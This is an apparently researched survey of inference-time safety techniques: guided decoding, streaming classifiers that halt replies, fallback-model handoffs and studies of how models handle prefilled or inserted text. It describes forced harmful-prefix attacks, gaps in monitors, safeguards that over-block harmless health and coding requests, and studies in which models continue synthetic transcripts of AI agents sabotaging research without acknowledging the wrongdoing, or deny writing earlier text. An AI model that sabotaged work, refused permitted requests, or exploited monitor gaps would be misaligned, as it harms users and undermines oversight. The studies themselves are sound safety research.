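The falling helpfulness scores are hard to interpret because the judge was told to count a refusal as unhelpful even when the user asks how to commit a crime. The scores for replies that were already safe are more informative. There, ARGS, controlled decoding and the CARDS rule reduced helpfulness, safety and similarity to the base reply, while the value filter caused no marked loss. On originally unsafe replies, the methods performed about equally well. All used the same estimator of V, and the team applied the CARDS rule to single tokens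 instead of segments, so the experiment compares ways of using a score, not the complete systems other researchers published.

The value filter also produced the replies most similar to the base model's, which may be partly due to how it draws tokens. It keeps the base model's first draw whenever that draw passes, so if every first draw passes, the reply is identical to the original. Controlled decoding makes a new random choice among its candidates at every step, so its wording would differ even if the weighting had no effect.

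Llama 3.1 8B labeled the estimator's training data for safety and also scored the results for harmlessness and helpfulness. If it consistently labels some kind of harm as safe, the estimator will learn the same error, and the scores won't reveal it. The researchers checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 256. The value filter offered the best trade-off between quality, as scored by a separate reward model, and similarity to the base model.

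Some of the paper's sample replies show how an intervention changes the text. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model said it did not endorse crime but could "certainly provide some", and then gave advice on planning heists. With the value filter, the reply kept that opening but continued with tips on appraising jewellery. It was safe and grammatical, but it answered a question the user had not asked. An intervention can also make a reply worse. When a user asked how to make petrol bombs, the base model refused, but the filtered version began in much the same way and then described a petrol bomb.

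### Searching more widely

A search can also keep several partial replies and extend the most promising ones. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes Llama 3 8B safer under an attack that forces the reply to begin with ten tokens of a harmful answer. With about 90 trillion calculations, choosing the best of several complete continuations reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against beam search guided by the safety score, and 80% of the time against a tree search.

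This was mostly because each branch needs its own call to the safety model, so a wide search uses much of its computation on scoring. Doubling the number of branches in beam search lowered the attack's success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but required 2.6 times as much computation. Letting the tree search look two steps further ahead lowered its rate from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test of only 32 prompts. If so, the improvement from looking further ahead amounts to a single reply. The continuations were also at most 32 tokens long, so choosing among complete ones took unusually little computation.

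Qiu and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training a safety model that scores every possible next token in one call. Their search with this model performed considerably better than choosing among complete continuations. The search considers only tokens that are already likely under the chat model, which is meant to keep the text grammatical and cohesive. ARGS similarly considers only the *k* most likely tokens.

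### Coherence and over-optimization

A strong enough search begins to exploit errors in the score. Suppose six candidate blocks are equally good and the estimates of V contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The block with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 0.13 better than it is. With 40 candidates, the gap grows to about 0.22. The search repeats this selection at every block.

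In the results for CARDS and similar methods, the guiding reward rises much faster than other measures of quality. In tests on Mistral 7B, Li, Wang and colleagues scored replies with the reward model that guided the search and also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 to rate them.

| Method | Guiding reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| Best of 20 full replies | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
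| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
| TreeBoN | 9.46 | 7.58 | 7.96 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Choosing the best of 20 replies raised GPT-4's rating two-thirds as much as CARDS did, with about a third of the gain in reward. CARDS's reward was 3.03 higher than TreeBoN's, but its GPT-4 rating was only 0.07 higher. The ratings never fell as the reward rose from ARGS to CARDS, so these results show no sign that the stronger search damaged the replies, but most of the additional reward came with little improvement in either judge's ratings.

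The decline is clearer in ARGS, where Khanov and colleagues found that raising the weight *w* improved the reward up to a point, after which both reward and coherence fell. They suggest that a heavy weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the whole reply. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as a baseline with a weight of 0.5 or 1, below the 1.5 in Khanov and colleagues' main results, though weights aren't directly comparable between reward models.

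Over-optimization can also change the length of replies. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. When they added a penalty to keep length constant, the steered model won a smaller share of comparisons against the base model, so some of the original gain may have come from length alone. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported that search against a learned score sometimes produced repetitive or very short solutions to math problems.

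One safeguard is to limit how far the search can move from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues kept the KL divergence below 10 nats because earlier research had found strong signs of over-optimization beyond that point. For their blockwise method with K candidates, the divergence is at most ln(K) − (K − 1)/K per block. With six candidates, this upper bound is 0.96 nats per block, or 2.9 for a three-block reply, about the same as for choosing the best of 50 complete replies. For a 500-token reply, which contains 16 blocks of up to 32 tokens, the bound rises to 15.3 nats. Settings that are safe for short replies may therefore allow over-optimization in long ones. Smaller blocks add more choices per reply, and Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence.

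The usual coherence scores would miss much of the damage. Khanov and colleagues measure coherence as the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the reply, and diversity as the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. A reply that stays on the subject but contradicts itself can score well on both. Drawing ARGS's tokens at random instead of always taking the best raised diversity from 0.670 to 0.772, while coherence stayed at about 0.525. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same measures on Mistral, where nine methods, including no intervention, all had coherence between 0.85 and 0.88.

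One sample reply from Quamar and colleagues contradicts itself. A user asks how to pick locks in order to steal, and the guided model begins with "You cannot", says that no known method avoids leaving evidence, and then adds, "The short answer is yes, lock picking is illegal". The paper doesn't mark where the system rejected a segment, so the contradiction may have come from the 7-billion-parameter model itself. The GPT-4o judge was instructed to compare replies only on harmlessness, which gave it no grounds to penalise the contradiction. It preferred STARS to the unguided Llama 7B in 60.2% of comparisons, and CARDS to the same model in 64.5%. In the paper's speed test, the two systems each won only about 51% of comparisons, so even the size of the safety gain is uncertain.

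## Safety classifiers that stop a chat reply while it is being written

A streaming classifier rescores the chat model's partial reply as it grows, and the service cuts the reply off when the score crosses a threshold. The score is used only to stop the reply, not to choose among continuations as in a guided search.

### How early a monitor can tell

A late flag leaves harmful text on the user's screen, but a very early one may stop a reply that was going to be fine. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a reply explains that poaching is illegal and harms local communities, then continues with "However, for those who are determined" and offers a step-by-step guide. A monitor that fired at the first mention of poaching would have cut off the warning, while one that waited for the first step of the guide would have let the user read that step.

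Their streaming content monitor scores every token, so its training data needed a label on every token. The team collected 29,000 prompts with replies, had a language model mark the harmful sentences, and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This is crude, since "kitchen" is labelled harmful if it appears in a sentence about making poison.

During training, a second scorer judged the whole reply, and the team rewarded the model for obeying a rule: if the reply is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful too. They measured obedience as

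1 − c(reply) + c(reply) × c(token)

where c(reply) is the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful and c(token) is the highest score of any single token. If the first is 0.9 and the second only 0.2, the result is 0.28. Raising the token score to 0.9 lifts it to 0.91. The token scorer therefore learns to raise an alarm somewhere in any reply that will turn out badly. Operators use only the token scorer in the live service.

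The monitor's macro F1, which averages its F1 scores on harmful and harmless replies, was between 95.6 and 97.9 for three model sizes. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained only on finished replies scored 92.8 on finished replies but 78.6 on replies still being written, where it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones. The streaming monitor of the same size wrongly stopped 2.3% of them.

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after 18% of its tokens. It caught about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. The 18% applies only to harmful replies, because the monitor has to process a harmless reply to the end before clearing it. The F1 score therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor would do if it processed only the first 18% of every reply. Harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so without a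 buffer a user would typically have read about 75 words before the stop.

Requiring 10 flagged tokens instead of 1 before stopping a reply increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from 99% to 91%.

These figures come from a dataset in which 44% of replies are harmful. If only 1% of replies in an ordinary chat service were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the 7-billion-parameter monitor would stop about 97 harmful replies and 226 harmless ones in every 10,000. If the service generated a replacement after every stop, 70% of the replacements would be for harmless replies.

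### The cost of holding back a sentence

Yu and colleagues replayed test replies in a simulation to estimate how much SentGuard's hidden buffer delays a reply. The average reply had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds.

| When the guard checks | Added delay at 20–160 tokens per second | Added delay at 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the full reply | 36 ms | 36 ms |
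| After each piece, with the model paused | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| After each piece, while the model writes the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At up to 160 tokens per second, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens, so each check finishes before they are written and only the last check adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes faster than the guard can check, and small delays build up. The user also has to wait for the first ten tokens before seeing anything. At 20 tokens per second, that takes about half a second, compared with a twentieth of a second for a single token.

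The first alarm on an unsafe reply came at sentence 1.72 on average, so with the buffer a user would usually see one sentence of it or none. But the results depend heavily on the test. SentGuard caught 83% of unsafe replies at the first sentence on WildGuardTest but only 55% on the team's own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers. By the second sentence, it had caught 90% on the team's set. False alarms ranged from 4.5% of safe replies on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

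Training on unfinished replies accounts for much of the early detection. SentGuard caught 89% of unsafe WildGuardTest replies within two sentences with this training, and 61% without it. Using a more capable model does not make up for the lack of training. When the team used GPT-5.5 as a guard without special training, it wrongly flagged 29% of the safe Safe-RLHF replies.

### Forecasting what the reply will become

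A monitor can also flag a reply before it contains anything harmful. StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), does this by predicting how harmful the likely continuations are. The paper's example is "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but will probably lead to some.

StreamGuard's training targets come from 16 sampled continuations of each partial reply, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. A safety classifier scored every completed reply, and the target is the average score. If the scores are 0 for safe and 1 for harmful, the target estimates the probability that the completed reply will be harmful, which is one minus the survival probability. That estimate applies to the four sampled models, not to the chat model that StreamGuard will monitor, so it would overstate the risk for a chat model that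 tends to correct itself halfway through a reply.

The team also tried using the lowest or highest score as the target, which shifted the balance between early flags and false alarms.

| Training target | Flagged in time | Never flagged | False alarms on safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

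"In time" means by the end of the first sentence that human or machine annotators marked as unsafe. The first two columns come from 813 unsafe replies, and in 91% of them the first sentence was already unsafe. The test therefore provides little evidence about replies that start safe and become unsafe later, which are the most likely to leave a long partial text on the screen. The false alarms come from a separate set of safe replies that share vocabulary with unsafe requests.

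Kavumba and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.5 on the unsafe replies, but this only restates the 95.1% that StreamGuard caught, because a set with no safe replies can't produce false alarms. On mixed test sets, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9, slightly higher than the 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects the point where a text has already become unsafe. The monitors tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than Llama 3 8B takes to write a token.

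A risk forecast is useful for deciding what to do after a stop. If the forecast is accurate, a 70% risk means that three in ten continuations from that point would be fine, so resampling from the same prefix would take 3.3 attempts on average to produce one. At a 98% risk it would take 50, and starting again or handing over makes more sense.

Some checks run after the reply instead of interrupting it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation for misuse just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The user already has the reply by then, so the method helps find misuse but can't block a harmful answer.

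### What Anthropic does after a stop

Anthropic documents its procedure in unusual detail. For Claude 4 models in 2025, it only ended the stream. As of late November 2026, developers can opt in to having the API, the interface their programs use to reach Claude, retry on a fallback model within the same request. With this on, the API by default picks the fallback model by the type of risk, such as cybersecurity or biology. Requests to reveal the model's internal reasoning have no recommended fallback, so those refusals stand.

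The API handles a half-written reply differently depending on whether the developer asked for streaming. In a streamed reply, the text already sent stays valid. The API inserts a marker that names both models, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. It receives only that text, without the first model's reasoning or its calls to tools such as a search engine or a code runner. In a non-streamed reply, the API drops the partial text, and the fallback model answers the original request without seeing that text. The developer pays for the dropped tokens either way.

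When the developer's program sends the conversation back to the API on the next turn, it keeps the text from both models and leaves the marker in place. It drops the reasoning that came before the marker, along with any call to a tool that the program itself was supposed to run. It keeps calls to tools on Anthropic's servers if they have a result.

For about an hour afterward, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This saves the developer from paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably stop again. Anthropic calls this "best-effort" and warns that the API may try the original model again at any time.

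Developers can instead run the retry from their own software, using code that Anthropic supplies. That code re-sends the original request and adds the fallback model's output to the open stream.

When a request is blocked, the Claude apps run it again on a less capable model, show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that a user who switches back may set off the same safeguard again, because the flagged request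 is still in the conversation.

### Where coherence can break

Anthropic publishes no coherence figures with this procedure, and the papers on the three streaming monitors report no scores for the text that follows a stop. The closest measurements come from other settings. The CARE and Antislop experiments scored whole repaired replies, and Xu and colleagues measured whether a model finished a cut-off word or phrase correctly. None of them separately measured how coherent a chat reply is at the point where one model takes over from another. The breaks described here are therefore inferred from the procedure's rules.

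If a user asks Claude Fable 5.1 to review some login code, Fable might find three faults in the code during its hidden reasoning and write, "This code has three faults. The first is". A classifier then stops it as it begins to describe an attack. In a streamed reply, Claude Opus 4.8 might continue from those words. Opus doesn't have Fable's reasoning, so it has to find three faults itself, and it could list different ones, pad the list or stop at two. In a non-streamed reply, Opus writes its own review from the start and states only the number of faults it has found.

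Tools create a similar problem. If Fable writes "I'll run the tests now" and a classifier stops it during the call, Opus receives the sentence without the call and might describe test results that don't exist. The sentence stays in the conversation on the next turn, still without a test run. If a web search on Anthropic's servers has already finished, Opus can't see the results while it completes the reply. They return to the conversation on the next turn and may contradict what Opus wrote.

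The two models may also have different limits on what they will write. If the first model is stopped after "Here is a working example of the attack:", the fallback model can comply, refuse or change the subject, but only complying fits that sentence. If the first model is stopped partway through a word, the fallback model may finish the word badly.

The break in the reply may be different when developers run the retry from their own software. Their code re-sends the original request, so the second model apparently starts its answer from the beginning while the first, partial answer is still on the user's screen. Unless the developer removes that text, the reply will have two openings.

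The choice of path also changes which replies users get. For example, the catering assistant's filter passes 90% of continuations after the soft opening and 10% after the crunchy one. Suppose the fallback model also splits its openings 50:50 and always avoids nuts.

| Procedure | Soft opening | Crunchy opening | Crunchy recipes with a splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-reply rejection, same model | 90% | 10% | None |
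| Fallback model starts afresh | 70% | 30% | None |
| Fallback model continues the text | 50% | 50% | Nine in ten |

When the fallback model starts over, half of all recipes come from the first model, in a 90:10 split, and half from the second, in a 50:50 split. When it continues the partial text, it keeps every opening. Only one soft recipe in ten contains a splice, so the splices are concentrated in recipes whose openings lead towards nuts. In a random sample of replies, splices would look rarer, and probably smoother, than they are in replies to requests that set off the filter.

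Starting the reply afresh keeps it coherent, but the conversation can still become inconsistent. Anthropic explains that most fallback models can't read the newer models' reasoning from earlier turns, so the API drops it. If a user is playing a guessing game and the first model chose its number only in its reasoning, the second model doesn't have that number and must pick a new one, which may conflict with hints already given. The return to the original model after about an hour can cause another inconsistency, this time without a refusal to explain it. Each model then has to treat text it did not write as its own, which affects persona as well as consistency.

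### Withdrawing text the user has seen

A service can also delete text from the screen after showing it. When a request ends in a refusal and there is no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. An app that shows the reply as it arrives would have to remove that text from the screen to follow this advice.

Withdrawal leaves no splice, but if the developer also removes the text from the transcript, the user has read something the model can't see. A user who has read two steps of a recipe may ask, "How long was the second step?", and the model may deny having given one or invent a new one. Leaving the text in the transcript would avoid this but risk further refusals. This too is inference, but it follows directly from what the user and the model can each see. A short notice that the service removed a partial answer would at least tell the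 user why the model can't refer to it.

### How often fallbacks happen

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many replies, so the rate per reply is lower. If every session had ten replies, each with the same independent risk, a 5% rate per session would mean about one reply in 200.

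Fallback rates vary widely around the average, depending on the subject. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 health questions from a public search dataset into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. The service sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the fallback model. The rate was 88.9% for cancer questions, 95% for questions containing the word "survive", and zero for questions about treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 questions, so most were evidently not dangerous by Google's standard.

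This was partly deliberate. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. In Anthropic's own testing, an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the same reduction applied to the 500 health questions, the rate would fall to about 7%, but Anthropic's figure covers a different mix of requests.

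Another estimate comes from Agents' Last Exam, an outside benchmark that tests AI agents on longer tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8% of the whole benchmark, so there is no obvious sign that the handoffs ruined the work, though the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

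These rates don't measure how often a fallback produces a reply that one model starts and another finishes. Adiniaev and colleagues say the rerouting they studied happened before Fable generated any answer, so the user would get a complete reply from one model. The rate of stops partway through a reply matters most for coherence, and it could be much lower than the rates above.

For newer models, the published evidence on false positives is mostly comparative. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in biology, the development of competing AI models or the extraction of reasoning. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic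 charges for it in those last three categories, because it measures few false positives there, but not in cybersecurity.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), links safeguards to a measurable drop in performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, but paddo notes that the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

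The newest pair keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Anyone with access to both could therefore test coherence directly by giving them the same harmless long tasks, picking out the replies in which a classifier stopped Fable partway, and having readers compare the text around each splice with Mythos's uninterrupted version.

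## Persona consistency after filtering and after a change of model

A persona can change in two ways when a service filters replies. The filter may reject some kinds of wording more often than others, so a character whose jokes often fail the check becomes blander, even though the model wrote every word. The service may also make a model continue from text it didn't write, for example when a fallback model completes another model's reply or takes over the conversation. The fallback model may imitate that text, contradict it or carry on in its own style.

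### Selecting replies that fit a character

An early experiment came close to testing a live persona filter, though with a model far weaker than current ones. In *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), people chatted with BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter model, in a fantasy role-playing game. Each side played an assigned character, but the model often took on its partner's identity. In one scene, it was playing a guest who meets a thief, but it said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

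The team trained a classifier to identify which character was speaking, even from an unfinished reply, and used it in two ways. BlenderBot keeps ten partial replies in progress at once. The first method, re-ranking, waits until all ten are finished and picks the one that the classifier rates as the best fit for the character. The second, PACER, also uses the classifier during generation. At about 5% of token positions, it adjusts the scores of the ten most likely next tokens for each partial reply according to how well each token would fit the character. It then re-ranks the finished replies.

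PACER is a form of guided search, since it never cuts off a reply to generate a replacement. Its results show what happens when a system selects for a persona, but they can't show the effect of a splice.

The team collected about 100 conversations per system, and the people chatting marked the faults in each reply. The team also tested a modified model that reprocesses its character profile as it generates text.

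| System | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one | Replies free of problems | Engagingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6.45% | 35.1% | 76.0% | 4.04 |
| Re-ranking | 5.56% | 34.7% | 80.3% | 4.14 |
| PACER | 4.27% | 33.7% | 73.9% | 3.96 |
| Profile re-reading | 4.82% | 28.4% | 81.6% | 4.18 |
| Profile re-reading and re-ranking | 2.23% | 14.7% | 84.4% | 4.24 |
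| Profile re-reading and PACER | 4.07% | 24.5% | 85.7% | 4.32 |

PACER reduced the number of identity mistakes by a third, but almost as many conversations still contained at least one. The published percentages are consistent with 50 mistakes spread across 34 conversations without a filter, and 34 mistakes spread across 34 conversations with PACER. If those counts are right, PACER prevented the model from repeating a mistake within a conversation but not from making the first one.

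The drop in problem-free replies under PACER, from 76.0% to 73.9%, is small enough to be chance. It may also reflect incomplete marking, because the rates for the five listed faults add up to only 23.7%, while 26.1% of replies were not marked problem-free. One fault did become more common, with the model getting the scene's location wrong in 4.9% of replies, up from 2.7%. The classifier judged who was speaking, so it was unlikely to penalise a mistake about the setting.

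PACER also lost its advantage over re-ranking in reducing mistaken identity when tested with a version of BlenderBot that could see more of the conversation. PACER reduced the rate only from 7.35% to 7.13%, while re-ranking reduced it to 4.81%. Both filters worked better with profile re-reading, probably because a filter can only choose among the candidates the model generates.

BlenderBot normally searches for the most probable reply, whereas most chat services draw tokens at random. When Shuster and colleagues re-ranked randomly drawn BlenderBot replies, people found mistaken identity in 8.68% of the replies and rated the conversations only 3.83 for engagingness. Of their tests, this one is the closest to resampling whole replies. But people did not rate randomly drawn replies without re-ranking, so the random sampling, rather than the re-ranking, may have caused the poor result.

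Re-ranking also changed the kind of identity mistake the model made. In a small sample produced with another search method, the model seemed to be talking to itself in 57% of mistakes without re-ranking and 12% with it. The share of mistakes about who the partner was rose from 17% to 31%. Names may explain part of the difference, because a model that greets its partner by its own character's name gives the classifier an obvious clue. In one example, the word "Mermaid" in a greeting raised the classifier's confidence that the sea witch was speaking from 55% to more than 99%.

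### Newer role-play methods

More recent work also adjusts token probabilities instead of cutting replies. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, do this without a separate classifier. For each trait in a character's profile, their system compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that trait in the prompt. The basic score for a token is

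ln[p(token | full profile) / p(token | profile without the trait)]

Suppose a character is boastful. If the word "champion" has a probability of 6% with that trait in the prompt and 2% without it, its score is ln(6%/2%) = ln(3), or about 1.10. The system favours high-scoring tokens and gives the most weight to the two traits that matter most in the current scene.

The gains over putting the profile in the prompt were modest. In comparisons on a set of Chinese fictional characters, GPT-4o chose Qwen2.5 7B's adjusted replies 48.7% of the time and its ordinary ones 38.5%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39.1% and 31.3%. The average score from a reward model trained to judge role-play rose from 2.83 to 2.85 for Qwen and from 2.62 to 2.81 for Llama. For Qwen at least, the written profile already accounted for most of the role-play quality.

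Better scoring models could make persona filters more accurate. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for role-play that ranked replies by preference 13% better than a conventional one. A service could use such a model to choose among finished replies.

Unlike these systems, which all select for the persona, a safety filter can accidentally select against it. Suppose a pirate character gives gruff replies 80% of the time and polite ones 20% of the time, and a filter for abusive language accepts 60% of the gruff replies and 95% of the polite ones. If the system rejects and resamples whole replies, the gruff share falls to 72%. This would be hard to notice in one reply, but each reply becomes input for the next, so a run of polite replies could make later ones more polite.

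### Inserted text and whether models notice it

Many developer interfaces allow prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and having the model continue as if it had written the text itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect prefilled text. They asked eight models everyday questions such as "Tea or coffee?" and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven different phrasings. They then inserted text that supported the other answer.

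The researchers inserted this text in three places. In some tests it was reasoning that broke off mid-sentence. In others it was the first 25 or so words of the answer, which resembles a spliced reply. In the rest it was a complete earlier reply, followed by a request for a final answer, which resembles a conversation moved to a fallback model.

After the model had replied, the researchers asked it whether any of its text had come from someone else. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inserted texts a model identifies and the share of its own texts it correctly labels as its own. Guessing scores 50%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was. It never labeled its own text as inserted, but it missed most of the insertions.

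| Where the text was inserted | Share Opus 4.5 identified | Share identified when the text imitated its usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, identifying 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never identified inserted text. The question mentioned possible tampering and required an immediate answer. Letting Opus reason first or describing possible signs of tampering raised its balanced accuracy on earlier replies from near chance to about 70%.

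The last column of the table suggests how Opus does this. In the main tests, each model wrote its own inserted text, under instructions to argue for a given side. When the researchers also gave it five of its normal answers to imitate, the insertions became almost undetectable. Having a different model rephrase the text multiplied the odds of detection by about five for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and by 23 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude models seem to judge by how closely the text resembles their usual writing, without a separate record of what they wrote.

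Whether a model recognizes inserted text as foreign is largely independent of whether it departs from that text. With inserted openings, Opus 4.5 argued for the inserted preference in 28% of cases and afterwards said that the text wasn't its own. With inserted earlier replies, it abandoned the inserted preference in 28% of cases without identifying the text as foreign. Conflict with the model's own preference had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of changing course by between 6.5 and 32. A fallback model may therefore keep up an unfamiliar tone that it could identify if asked, but reverse an opinion it doesn't share.

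### What models write after inserted text

Wang and colleagues had another model classify the replies in which Opus 4.5 departed from the inserted preference. A reply could fall into more than one category.

| What Opus 4.5 did | After an inserted opening | After an inserted earlier reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered, with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" | 70.3% | 46.7% |
| Changed position without comment | 25.7% | 53.3% |
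| Explicitly corrected the earlier text | 32.4% | 21.9% |
| Broke off with a phrase such as "wait" | 6.8% | 0% |

One inserted opening praised colour-coding folders for engaging the brain "in ways that text labels simply". Opus finished the sentence with "cannot match" and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". The join is grammatical, but the character's stated preference reverses after one sentence. A coherence check that examined only the join would miss the reversal.

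When Opus commented on the inserted text, it usually treated that text as its own. For example, after an inserted reply in favour of open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially". Opus was giving a motive for an answer it hadn't written, and a user would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

Opus changed course more often when the inserted text was more objectionable, but it almost never disowned the text. The team repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus departed from the inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, up from 49% for everyday preferences, while its balanced accuracy in identifying the text fell from 67% to 53%. Among 493 replies that changed course, essentially none said that someone else had written the earlier text. In one, Opus said its first response had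 been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Wang and colleagues tested whether models mention tampering unprompted. They replaced one assistant reply in each of 198 existing conversations, usually with text from another model, and asked 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the inserted reply was about a programming tool called LangChain, and Claude Sonnet 4 simply continued the original discussion.

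The same models could often spot the replacement when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The models had not written the original replies either, so this test measures whether they can identify the reply that doesn't match the rest. A fallback model is in a similar position, since it may receive a transcript with several authors.

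Models sometimes disown or apologise for inserted text. Opus 4.5 wrote that earlier replies admitting to fraud "are not things I would actually say". GPT-5.2 apologised for the random passages that Huang and colleagues had put in its earlier replies. Both are single examples, and in both the inserted text was flagrantly wrong. A fallback model would have much less reason to disown or apologise for an ordinary reply from a well-behaved model.

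Models often continue a transcript containing serious misconduct without acknowledging that it was wrong. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong in 48% of its continuations, but most models did so less than 10% of the time, even when they stopped the misconduct. When asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. The experiment included no comparable transcripts written by Opus itself, so the 88% may partly reflect a refusal to accept responsibility for bad behaviour.

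Formatting can also change whether a model identifies a text as its own. Testing software had accidentally added hidden tags to some chat transcripts. With the tags present, Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of the transcripts instead of 10%. A service that marks handoffs could cause the same effect if its marker reaches the model's input.

### How unfamiliar text affects a model's certainty

Models respond to unfamiliar text even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

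H = −Σ p(token) × ln p(token)

For the toy model that follows "The dog chased" with "cat", "ball" or "car", the entropy is 0.85 nats. The entropy would be zero if the model were certain of the next word.

The researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. Llama 3.1 70B showed no difference before chat training. These models are well behind current ones, but the trend with size suggests the effect would not disappear in larger models.

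A shared persona reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Even when all five models were told to act as a pirate, each was most certain when reading its own pirate text. In another test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote as one of eight characters and read the text as another. Its entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when it used its default assistant persona both times. A fallback model given the same character description as the first model will therefore probably still be less certain when reading the first model's lines than when reading its own.

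Text that a model wrote itself can be out of distribution when it follows a different question. Asked to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", a chat model tends to choose a food before writing its first word. Researchers inserted the opening "Haggis is", which the same model had written when asked specifically about haggis. In all eight topics tested, inserting such an opening raised the entropy of the text that followed, compared with the same opening after its original question.

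Llama 3.1 70B could also report such insertions when told to check for them. In five subjects, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the opening of its answer had been prefilled. The researchers then replaced its stored calculations for the general question with those for the specific one, leaving the answer unchanged. The probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. The model was evidently comparing the answer with what it would have written in response to the question.

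### Why a model's own resampled text is different

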